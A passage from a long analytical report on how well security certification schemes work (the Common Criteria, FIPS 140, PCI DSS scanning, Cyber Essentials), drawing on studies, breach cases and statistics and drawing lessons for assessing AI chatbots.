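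Banks approved the payment terminals, but when criminals copied a card, the bank often blamed the loss on the customer's carelessness or even fraud. This is an example of what economists call moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else pays for their mistakes. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Anderson (2020) describes the certifier's role in such cases as a "liability shield". A bank that used certified equipment can tell a court that it followed industry practice. It needs a certificate for this defence, but has much less reason to care how thoroughly the laboratory examined the equipment.

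Certification can attract the wrong applicants. Anderson and Fuloria cite Ben Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, a voluntary seal for trustworthy websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random sites, because buying the seal was cheaper for bad operators than cleaning up their sites. By the arithmetic in the opening section, such a seal should lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that a site is trustworthy.

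GCHQ replied that the national body takes a direct part in each certification, which counters any "race to the bottom" among laboratories. This is a fair defence in the case of the terminals, since the banks skipped the step meant to keep the laboratory honest. APACS argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports, although GCHQ pointed out that the Common Criteria itself requires publication. Murdoch and colleagues, though critics, accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories, because government evaluators had been so slow under the Orange Book.

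ROCA and EUCLEAK weaken GCHQ's defence, because national bodies reviewed those evaluations and did not catch the flaws. The two cases do not prove that payment was the cause, since both flaws were subtle and an honest, well-funded laboratory might have missed them. According to Roche's timeline, his work on EUCLEAK lasted from 2022 to 2024 and included a failed first attempt.

Anderson's claim that strictness varies between countries is easier to check. He rates German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult, Dutch ones as middling, and Spanish ones as easy. Compliance with the 18-month rule only partly matches his ranking. Spain did badly, with 43% of products complying, but the Netherlands did far better than Germany. However, compliance with that rule is only one measure of strictness, and it doesn't show how hard the laboratories tried to break the products.

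Drimer, Anderson and colleagues proposed changing the incentives with a mandatory reward of $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4 for anyone who finds a flaw in a certified product that the public has to rely on. The national bodies would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money. Anderson and Fuloria are more optimistic about industrial control systems, because the plant owner who buys the equipment also suffers if a saboteur gets in, and so has reason to want a demanding certifier.

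A council with a chatbot is closer to the bank's position. A lenient assessment saves it money, and if the chatbot leaks a medical letter, much of the harm falls on the resident. A council that assesses itself does not even need to look for a lenient laboratory. A fine or a compensation claim would restore some of the incentive to be strict, but only if somebody discovered the leak and traced it to the chatbot.

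### The UK's move to principles-based assurance

According to Anderson, the UK government had decided by 2017 that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. From 2019 GCHQ no longer licensed laboratories or approved certifications under the scheme, though UK organisations can still use certificates from other countries.

The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has since turned to principles-based assurance, the approach behind the 2025 product claims described in the opening section. This approach uses claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

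For the 2008 terminals, for example, the claim might be that nobody can capture a customer's PIN as it passes between the card and the terminal. The vendor's evidence might be a test showing that the terminal shuts down when someone opens the case. The vendor would then need an argument that an attacker has to open the case to reach the line carrying the PIN, which the researchers showed was false. Writing the argument down gives the assessor a specific statement to test, though it does not make the argument true. Under a checklist, the working tamper switch alone could have earned a pass.

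An independent facility approved by the NCSC assesses the vendor's evidence. The UK still issues certificates for products, but they certify the process rather than the product itself.

This approach solves only part of the problem. If vendors choose and pay the facilities, the facilities have the same reason to be lenient as the Common Criteria laboratories. A written argument would also have been little help against ROCA or EUCLEAK. The vendor could have argued soundly from test results that its keys were strong, and the assessor would have needed to know of an unpublished weakness to object.

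## FIPS 140 and the gap between a validated module and a secure device

Under the Common Criteria, evaluators judge almost any kind of product against claims its vendor wrote. The United States and Canada jointly run a narrower scheme that covers only cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and shows who signed it. Products are tested against a US government standard called FIPS 140. Testers can settle many of the questions by calculation, so if any security certificate deserves trust, this one should.

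### What the programme validates

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program validates cryptographic modules, the chips or software that do the cryptographic work inside a product, rather than whole devices. The vendor draws a boundary around the module and describes its contents in a public document called the security policy. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, as under the Common Criteria. The programme's own reviewers then check the laboratory's report. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) gives a total of over 5,000 validated modules since the programme began.

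NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-2, 2001) sets four security levels. Ordinary software can reach Level 1. At Level 2, hardware must show when someone has tampered with it, and the module must check that its operator is authorised. Level 3 hardware must also resist intruders who try to reach the keys, and Level 4 hardware must detect a break-in from any direction. The levels mostly grade physical protection, and the encryption can be identical at all four.

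A validation also depends on how the customer runs the module. NIST's certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library applies only "when operated in approved mode", and gives no assurance about keys that other software loads into the library. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) relays a sales engineer's remark that over 90% of one vendor's customers buy validated devices for storing keys and then turn approved mode off. The figure is second-hand, but any customer who does this is running a configuration that the certificate does not cover.

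### Tests with right answers

AES, the standard encryption method, has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of text. A laboratory can therefore feed a module thousands of inputs and compare the results with answers it worked out separately. Two laboratories should reach the same verdict, and testers are likely to notice a mistake in the core of a cipher because it usually corrupts almost every output.

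Some mistakes affect only unusual inputs. In 2012 an outsider reported one in a validated module from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. According to NIST's *Notices*, when data had certain lengths, the module could miscalculate the code that protects it against alteration. Laboratory testing had not caught this, but after the report anyone could check the output against the published method.

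The programme can rely on such tests because cryptographers try to break an algorithm in public, often for years, before NIST approves it. The laboratory then only has to show that the module implements the approved algorithm correctly.

Machine learning lacks both parts of this arrangement. No standards body has approved a design for a language model that resists prompt injection, so a laboratory has nothing to compare a model with. There is also no list of correct outputs to test against. The council's chatbot, for example, could answer a question about a planning application in many acceptable ways.

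### USB drives that did not depend on the password

On 18 December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read several encrypted USB drives without the password, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Cerified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*. The drives used AES with a strong key, and SySS did not break the encryption. The weakness was in a program on the user's computer that checked the password and then told the drive to unlock. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reports that the program sent the same unlocking message for every password, so anyone able to send that message could read the data.

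At least three of the affected models, two from SanDisk and one from Verbatim, had FIPS 140-2 validations. Press reports differ on whether Kingston's affected drives were validated. Route Fifty lists them as not validated, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the drives had Level 2 certificates. Kingston recalled its drives, and SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates.

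NIST initially judged that the fault lay in the software authorising decryption, not in the certified module. It began to consider whether to change its process, but had not revoked the certificates when Route Fifty reported the story.

NIST was right about where the program ran, but its defence is only partly convincing. The drive was inside the boundary, and it accepted one fixed message as proof that the user had entered the password. Level 2 requires the module to check that its operator is authorised, which a fixed message can hardly establish. A tester who asked how the drive was unlocked would have had reason to look at both sides of the boundary.

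SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011), revised 18 months after the disclosure, still excludes the files supplied on the drive from the module boundary because they "cannot lead to a compromise of the module's security". That may have been true of the corrected drive. NIST sometimes warns buyers about such exclusions. NIST's *Certificate #1397*, for an Imation drive that was not among those reported, carries a caveat that the supplied files are "excluded from validation". The same certificate includes a description of the drive as designed to be the world's most secure, so a hurried buyer could easily remember that description and forget the caveat.

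The problem persists. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* (Unmitigated Risk, July 2026) describes several validated modules that rely on U-Boot, a program that starts a device and can check that its firmware is genuine. Researchers at the security firm Binarly, which the article's author advises, found flaws in the U-Boot code that reads a firmware file before and around the signature check, though the cryptography was sound. Certification records may name the vendor's version of U-Boot, but they do not show whether that version has the flaws.

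### Dual_EC_DRBG and a suspect standard

Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable, so modules contain random number generators. In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which relied on constants supplied by the NSA. The following year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the generator's output predictable. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA did so, but in September 2013 newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. That month NIST advised against using the generator, and in 2015 it dropped the generator from the revised standard.

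808bits includes Dual_EC_DRBG in a list of flaws that reached customers in validated modules. A laboratory could not have caught the flaw by comparing outputs, because a module that followed the standard gave every expected output. NIST had to correct the standard, and took six years after the public warning to advise against the generator. A certification scheme for AI that listed approved defences would run the same risk, since a developer could install a listed defence as described and pass even if it did not work.

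### DUHK and the fixed key

An older approved generator, ANSI X9.31, had a different weakness. It combined a changing internal state with a key, and anyone who knew the key and saw enough output could work out the state and predict later random numbers, including those used to make encryption keys. But as Janovsky (2022) points out in *Do security certification schemes improve security?*, the rules did not require the generator's key to be secret. Some vendors therefore put the same key in every copy of their software.

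Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger published the resulting attack in 2017 under the name DUHK, short for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". They searched the public certification documents for affected products and, according to Janovsky, reviewed 1,411 certificates. Some vendors had described the fixed key in their security policies. The laboratories and the programme's reviewers had these policies but still passed the modules because the rules did not forbid a fixed key.

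NIST had already retired the generator when the attack appeared. At the start of 2016 it began moving modules that relied on it to a "historical" list, which agencies should not use for new purchases. The programme usually does this when a method becomes obsolete. NIST's *Archived Notices* records the same treatment in 2017 for modules that used an old way of encrypting keys. Retirement protects new buyers but does not repair devices already in use.

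SanDisk's validated USB drive also ended up on the historical list. According to NIST's record, this was because of the change of random number generator, not the flaw that SySS had found.

Vendors could return to the active list by replacing the generator and having a laboratory retest the module. NIST offered to waive its fee for this, but only if the submission contained no other security updates, which gave vendors a reason not to fix other flaws at the same time.

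### Minerva and the doubly certified smartcard

The Athena IDProtect smartcard was vulnerable to attack even though it was validated under FIPS 140 and certified under the Common Criteria. Jančár, Švenda and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the security certifications landscape*, describe finding a flaw, which they named Minerva, in the card and in five software libraries. The time that each took to produce a digital signature depended on a secret number, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could recover the private key. The later EUCLEAK attack used the same kind of leak.

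Tests with known answers cannot detect this leak, because every signature was valid. A tester has to time the module as well as check its output. The newer FIPS 140-3 covers such leaks under "non-invasive security", but NIST's 2026 certificate for the Go library marks that section as not applicable.

The researchers could read the libraries' source code and report the problem in a few emails. They had no source code for the smartcard, and Athena no longer existed. Its new owner, NXP, notified the customers it knew of and traced the flaw to a library from the chip maker Atmel, without giving details. The team then searched the certification documents for other products that might share the library, and later automated such searches in sec-certs, the tool behind the Common Criteria statistics. They report no action by either certification programme.

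### Why a security fix can cost a product its validation

A laboratory tests one version of a module. If the vendor fixes a flaw, the fixed version is a different module, and the vendor needs the programme's approval before calling it validated. In 2020 NIST stated that it viewed unvalidated cryptography as providing "no protection", so the data would count as "unprotected plaintext". A US federal agency whose validated module has a known flaw may therefore have to choose between keeping the flaw and installing a fix that leaves its data unencrypted in NIST's view.

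The rule prevents a vendor from validating one careful version and then selling anything under the same certificate. But while a new version awaits approval, the compliant version may be less secure than the new one.

NIST has a shorter route for modified modules. In 2018 it charged $4,000 to review a retested module, compared with $8,000 to $10,000 for a new one. Vendors can also reduce the number of changes that affect the validation. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) describes moving the cryptography out of the main part of the operating system into a small separate file, so that the rest can be rebuilt without changing the validated part. This makes patching easier, but it also puts more code outside the boundary, where the fault in the USB drives' software lay.

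Validation can lag a software release by more than a year. OpenSSL 3.5, which added encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, came out in April 2025, and its validated module followed about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Amazon received certificates for version 4 of its AWS-LC library that same month, when version 5 was already under review. After validation, product makers still have to build the module into their own software and test it, and customers who cannot rebuild a product have to wait for its maker.

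### The queue and the move to FIPS 140-3

The programme's reviewers account for much of the delay. As of early 2026, the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If the council's supplier replaced its language model every three months, a certificate that took that long would cover a model about three versions old.

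NIST's programme manager told an advisory board that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, although the NIST laboratory that houses the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent 341 days on the Modules in Process list in 2025 and 2026, including 250 days waiting for a review to begin.

By November 2026, few modules were waiting like that. The table combines the stages in NIST's *Modules In Process* with a count of entries in NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November.

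| Stage | What happens | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | NIST waits for its fee | 2 |
| Pending resubmission | The laboratory answers comments from a quick first check | 15 |
| Pending review | The module waits for a reviewer to start | 12 |
| Review | The programme's reviewers study the laboratory's report | 72 |
| Comment resolution | The laboratory and reviewers settle questions | 70 |
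| Finalization | Both make a last check | 3 |
| Not shown | NIST does not list the module by name | 8 |
| Total | | 182 |

Eight of the 12 modules awaiting review had waited less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage devices, had waited 11 to 15 months. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, reported that the programme had told laboratories there would be no queue by mid-2026. The programme nearly achieved this, but it also planned narrower reviews for some simpler modules, so less checking may explain part of the improvement.

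The reviewers were also moving to a new standard, FIPS 140-3, which takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes. The programme began accepting modules for testing against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 modules in April 2022. By February 2024 only 19 modules had passed under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. To reduce the backlog, NIST offered provisional validations to modules submitted before 2024. Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026.

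FIPS 140-2 certificates reached the end of their active life on 21 September 2026, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), though NIST's own page gives both 21 and 22 September. All remaining certificates were due to move to the historical list. Agencies can still buy and use those modules for existing systems. The change did not make any module weaker, and a buyer who sees "historical" has to look up the reason, which could be an old edition of the standard or a retired algorithm.

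### Evidence in the programme's favour

Validation can improve a module before anyone buys it. Townsend Security, which sells encryption products and so has an interest in saying this, wrote after the USB case that the process "almost always" uncovers something to fix. The queue gives its claim some support. On 24 November 2026, 70 modules were in comment resolution, where laboratories may have to run further tests as well as correct documents. However, NIST does not publish what the comments are about, and many probably concern paperwork.

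The validated encryption in the USB drives also held up, and SySS had to bypass it. 808bits criticises the certificates but credits the programme with driving a generation of worthless encryption products off the market, and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers. This is plausible, because an invented cipher would not be on the approved list and a badly broken implementation of AES would fail its first tests.

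Validation can occasionally introduce a flaw. 808bits describes a YubiKey flaw that came from the self-tests FIPS 140 requires, which made the validated key weaker than the ordinary one sold alongside it.

The programme's public documents, like those of the Common Criteria, also help outsiders trace flaws. The search for products exposed to DUHK depended on them.

Good figures on what the laboratories catch would make the case much stronger. The programme's reviewers see each report, so NIST is well placed to publish how many modules failed a test on first submission, how many of those failures would have exposed data, and how many vendors gave up.

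## Payment card rules and the checking of online shops

To measure which faults examiners in the payment card industry catch, researchers built an online shop with many known faults and had companies certify it.

The shop had to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa led the work on the first version in 2004, and in 2006 Visa and four other card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. A shop that wants to take cards has to satisfy its bank, which has to satisfy the card companies, though US federal law does not require compliance.

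### How a merchant shows that it complies

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe the proof that banks ask merchants for. Merchants of every size answer a self-assessment questionnaire and have an approved scanning vendor test their website over the internet with software every quarter. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, who inspects network settings and interviews staff. For merchants with between one and six million, the need for an audit varies. Most merchants process far fewer transactions and never have an on-site audit.

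Which questionnaire a merchant completes depends on how it handles cards. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* lists a separate form for shops that use only approved encrypting terminals and store no card data electronically. Merchants that do not qualify for a simpler form must complete Questionnaire D. This gives merchants a reason to hold less data, much as the council in the earlier chatbot example gained from using a chatbot with a narrow function.

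Rahaman and colleagues counted 340 questions in the version of Questionnaire D then in use. Of these, 271 concerned company policies or the capabilities of the merchant's software, which no outside scanner could check. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69. About nine in ten answers therefore depended on the merchant's honesty and competence. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, though a card company could fine the merchant after a breach. The PCI Security Standards Council has since revised the form, and its *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D* (2024) follows version 4.0.1 of the standard.

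### A test shop with 35 planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues built their shop from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and planted 35 faults in it. An outside scanner could detect 29 of them but not the other six, which concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers. Under the standard and the Council's guide for scanning vendors, a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 detectable faults before the shop can pass.

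The researchers used six scanning services, which charged up to $2,995 a year. Four were on the Council's approved list, and the other two sold scans without approval. Each service first scanned the shop with every fault in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service told them to fix and had it scan again, to find the fewest repairs needed to pass.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The table counts only the 29 faults that a scanner could have found.

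| Scanning service | Approved by the Council | Faults found at first | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (one shared system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Some totals in the last column are one lower than the sum of the individual results, which makes little difference. Even Scanner 2 left seven faults that the merchant should have been required to fix. All six services missed three of these. One was a login that could send passwords over an unencrypted connection, and the other two would have let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through the login forms.

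The services can be partly excused for missing faults, because some faults are hard to find from outside. They did scan the shop, and its logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each service. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the faults the services missed. One found one of the two database faults, and another detected the unencrypted login.

Passing a shop despite finding a fault is harder to excuse than missing the fault. All six services noticed that the database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guide, but only two required a fix. Scanner 2 also mistook the shop's currency selector for a database fault. The researchers had to rewrite working code to get Scanner 2's certificate, while the real database faults on the login pages remained.

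To win approval, a scanning vendor pays a fee and examines a test site that the Council supervises. The Council told the researchers that it keeps changing these sites so that vendors cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes vendors after complaints from customers. But a merchant whose faulty shop passes has little reason to complain, and, like the makers of Common Criteria products, it chooses and pays its own examiner. One shop and six services are too few to estimate how often insecure shops pass, but all six services passed this one, which suggests that the rate is high for shops with similar faults.

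### The same rules applied to live shops

In May 2019 Rahaman and colleagues tested 1,203 live websites that took card payments. Some tests could have disrupted a real business, so their tool checked for only 17 of the 29 faults. It found at least one fault on 94% of the sites. On 86% it found at least one fault that the merchant should have had to fix before passing, and 43% had two or more.

The researchers could not see whether each site had passed a scan. They assumed that most had, because banks require it, though some banks may not check. Much of the 86% also comes from one fault, which the tool found on 63% of sites. These sites loaded program code from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. The fault harms customers only if somebody alters the code, for example to steal card details.

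Other faults were rarer but easier to exploit. About 14% of sites did not move visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran remote-access software with known flaws, and 5% exposed their database to the internet. Of the 105 sites from the bottom of a list of the million most visited, 27 exposed their database, compared with none of the 288 from the top. Less popular shops probably have fewer technical staff, and they are less likely to need an assessor.

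### What perfect compliance leaves in place

Better scanning would not fix faults in the rules themselves. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain if an organisation followed a standard to the letter. Teams of researchers read three US standards line by line: PCI DSS version 3.2, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and a standard for the electricity grid. They kept only the problems they agreed on.

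They found 148 problems, of which 81 were in the tax rules, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid standard. Four practitioners who worked with the standards then judged 49 of them, a sample weighted towards the more serious. The practitioners confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. Only one practitioner judged the PCI DSS problems, and he confirmed 18 of 20. The findings are expert opinions about what could go wrong, not a measure of how many breaches the wording caused.

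PCI DSS covered only the part of a network that held card data, so a firm could pass with no security on the rest, where an intruder might enter first. The standard also set no deadline for fixing faults that specialists found when a firm hired them to attack its systems.

Other clauses encouraged or required worse practice. In two places, PCI DSS required assessors to check a security measure only if the firm had installed it, so a firm could avoid the risk of failing by not installing it. The tax rules required staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write them down.

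### The Target breach

In September 2013 the US retailer Target received a certificate of compliance with PCI DSS. On 12 November intruders entered its network, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month they had installed malware on most of Target's tills, and they took the details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them, according to press reports collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The company learned of the theft when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

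The card industry and Target gave different impressions of what the certificate had meant. Both testified at a hearing in March 2014, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators that the company had met about 300 requirements, including the separation of its card systems from the rest of its network. Ellen Richey of Visa said that Visa had never seen a breach in which the victim was "fully in compliance" at the time. She was speaking of breaches in general, not presenting a finding about Target.

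Both statements could be true if Target complied in September but no longer did by November. The assessor may instead have missed something, or Target may have complied throughout and the rules may not have been enough to protect it. The committee's staff named requirements that Target might have broken, such as removing default accounts, but they had no forensic results. Target told investors that the assessor had examined the part of its network that handled card data. The contractor's login was for a different part, used for billing and contracts.

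Visa's claim is also weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds. Suppose that a firm meets each of 300 requirements 99% of the time, and that lapses are independent of each other. On any given day, the chance that it meets all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If about 95% of all firms failed to comply with the standard, investigators would find about 95% of breached firms out of compliance even if the standard did nothing for security. To show that compliance helps, Visa would need evidence that similar firms without a breach complied more often. The tests of live shops suggest that many of those firms do not comply either.

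### The argument against checkbox compliance

Critics of "checkbox compliance" argue that organisations put their effort into whatever an assessor will check, and that passing the check then replaces security as the goal. When something goes wrong, the organisation can deflect blame by pointing to its pass.

Audits take a lot of time. New York City's compliance team spent about four months preparing for an audit against the tax rules. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that firms often delay repairs, then put one or two people on them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Without the inspection, though, the firms might have made those repairs even later.

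The evidence that passing a check replaces the goal of security is stronger. All four practitioners had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. The test shop shows the risk, because an owner who relied on any of its six certificates would not have known about the weak login forms. But some organisations treat a standard as a minimum. New York's team rejected two of the researchers' findings because its own practice already went further than the tax rules. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own measures where they see gaps in the rules they must follow.

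Whether passing an assessment shifts the blame depends on the law and on contracts. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have implemented suitable controls, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. A certificate alone might not be enough, because the protection depends on the controls. In the card industry, passing mostly does not shift the blame. Visa and MasterCard can move part of the banks' losses onto a merchant that broke the rules, and if investigators nearly always find a broken rule, an earlier certificate gives the merchant little protection.

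### The case for a floor

Defenders of these standards reply that a minimum helps organisations that would otherwise do nothing. Lynch (2018), in *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity?*, quotes a manager at a security company who calls NIST's standards a "really great step" but not the end of the work.

The test shop supports this reply as well as the criticism. To satisfy the approved services, the researchers had to remove between 10 and 21 faults, including a database with no password on its main account. The live shops fit this pattern. The tool found none whose database accepted that default login, and none that let visitors browse its file directories. Both faults were gone from the test shop by the time any service passed it. The tool did find unencrypted connections and exposed databases, which most or all of the services had missed or excused. However, newer software may ship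 without the first two faults, and the researchers had no comparable shops outside the scheme.

From 2006 Visa pressed merchants to stop storing the most sensitive card data, such as the full contents of the magnetic stripe. By March 2013 all the larger merchants had confirmed that they did not store it. They were reporting on themselves, but the Target theft is consistent with their answers, because the thieves captured card details as the tills read them. Visa also told the senators that compliance "greatly reduces" the risk of a breach, but gave no figures comparing compliant and non-compliant merchants.

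A small shop that has fixed ten faults is probably harder to attack than before, so the scheme may be worth having even though its certificates are unreliable. A buyer who sees the certificate still cannot tell which faults the scanning service looked for, or which ones it found and let through.

### A precise rulebook compared with a code of principles

Rahaman and colleagues could run their experiment because the card rules are precise. The Council's guide lists faults for which a shop must fail, so anyone can count it as a mistake when a shop with one of those faults passes. EN 304 223 sets no pass mark for its requirement to "withstand" attacks, so nobody could count an assessor's mistakes in the same way.

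Precise rules go out of date, so somebody has to keep rewriting them. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS raised the minimum password length from seven characters to 12, according to SecurityMetrics' *Performing an SAQ-D version 4.0 Merchant Self-Assessment* (2023). It also added monitoring for malicious code that steals card details from a shop's web pages. Most of the new rules took effect on 31 March 2025, almost six years after the researchers found unchecked outside code on 63% of live sites.

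Precise rules can also be too narrow. One clause in version 3.2 restricted an old type of web program that could reach card data but did not mention newer types that could do the same. A long standard can also be vague. PCI DSS had 851 controls, yet Stevens and colleagues traced 39 of its 46 problems to ambiguous wording or missing detail.

A broad principle lasts longer, but somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Edith Ramirez, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defended a general duty to take "reasonable" precautions, arguing that what is reasonable changes with technology. Senator John Thune relayed the complaint that this gives companies too little guidance. The FTC can investigate a company and take action if its precautions were unreasonable, and it had brought 50 data security cases by the time of the hearing.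 EN 304 223 does not provide for a body with such powers.

The Council also keeps its scanning guide and test sites separate from the standard, so it can change them without rewriting the standard. A scheme for AI could likewise state the broad requirement in its standard and separately maintain a set of chatbots with planted faults for approving testers. The scheme's owner would have to keep replacing the faults, as the Council does.

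## Self-assessment under Cyber Essentials and in US defence contracting

Most merchants answer the card industry's questionnaire themselves, and a scanner can check only a few of their answers. Governments have relied on self-assessment too. Under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, organisations assess themselves against a short list of controls, and an outside reviewer looks at their answers. The US Department of Defense has accepted scores that its suppliers gave themselves against a much longer list.

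### Five controls and an outside reviewer

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to stop common internet attacks, which need little skill because the tools are easy to get. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) describes its five controls, which require an organisation to run firewalls, configure its systems securely, limit access to the people who need it, keep its malware protection up to date and install security updates. Since October 2014 the government has required the certificate from suppliers that handle sensitive and personal information.

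DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes the basic level as a "verified self-assessment". The organisation answers questions about the controls, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. Organisations renew their certificates every year.

A reviewer who reads only a firm's written answers will catch a firm that admits to a fault or contradicts itself, but not one that is honestly mistaken. Suppose a firm believes all 50 of its laptops have the latest updates, but five do not. Its written answer will look correct. An assessor who picks five laptops at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the outdated ones, and one who picks ten has a 69% chance. Sampling can also make firms more careful beforehand, because they do not know which laptops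 the assessor will choose.

Generalist staff can check the Cyber Essentials controls. An IT manager with no security training can find out whether a laptop has its updates, and an assessor can repeat the check and get the same result. Organisations certified under broader schemes can still lack such basics. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system certificate, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their failings.

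The reviewers are not entirely independent of the organisations they assess. Ten of the 33 certified organisations the evaluators interviewed said their certification body regularly gave them useful advice. Small firms need that help, but a certification body may be reluctant to fail a firm for following its advice.

### What the Lancaster University researchers tested

Supporters of the scheme most often quote the claim that its controls deal with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. It comes from a government-funded 2015 report by Such and colleagues at Lancaster University. They drew 200 known software and hardware flaws at random from a public catalogue for 2013 and 2014. They then interviewed four small firms (in finance, specialist services, web development and hospitality), modelled each firm's network on paper, and judged whether the five controls would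 stop an attacker from using each flaw.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, gives separate results for the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the four firms.

| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the attack | 131 | 95 |
| Partly stopped it | 61 | 40 |
| Did not stop it | 8 | 2 |

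The 99% therefore includes flaws that the controls only partly dealt with. The controls fully stopped about two thirds. Of the 40 partial cases in the second column, 38 depended on the software maker issuing an update, and the firm remained exposed until it did.

DSIT's evaluation also repeats the finding that none of the flaws would have been stopped without the controls. This comparison overstates the scheme's benefit, because few firms have no controls at all. One of the four firms already used a firewall, for example. A certificate makes less difference to a firm that was already installing most of its updates.

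The researchers relied on interviews and reviews of how each firm had set up its systems, and did not attack any networks, because small firms rarely have a spare system to test on. Two researchers judged each flaw independently, assuming that the firm applied the controls almost perfectly. The study therefore did not test whether certification ensures that firms apply the controls. Such and colleagues note that a certified firm may not follow the guidelines fully, and leave that question to future work. Their results show that the five controls are well chosen, but a buyer also needs to know how often certified firms have them in place.

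The study left out insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so its findings would have little bearing on text planted in the case files of the council in the earlier example. The closest parallel is the eight flaws that the controls could not stop. They were built into products that nobody could update, and the researchers advised small firms to avoid such products "at all costs". The maker of a language model also cannot simply patch the model's tendency to obey planted text, so a certificate for the council's laptops and firewalls would not remove that weakness.

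### The insurance claims and the selection problem

The government's strongest evidence comes from insurance claims. DSIT cites the NCSC's finding that, in 2022, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark put the figure at 92% and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security.

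Neither figure proves that, because firms choose whether to apply. By February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. If the careful firms are the ones that apply, certified firms will make fewer claims even if the certificate has no effect.

An invented example gives a sense of how large this effect could be. Suppose that each year careful firms make one claim per 100 firms, that careless firms make ten, and that certification has no effect at all. If 90% of certified firms are careful, they make

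0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 claims per 100 firms.

If only 10% of uncertified firms are careful, they make

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 claims per 100 firms.

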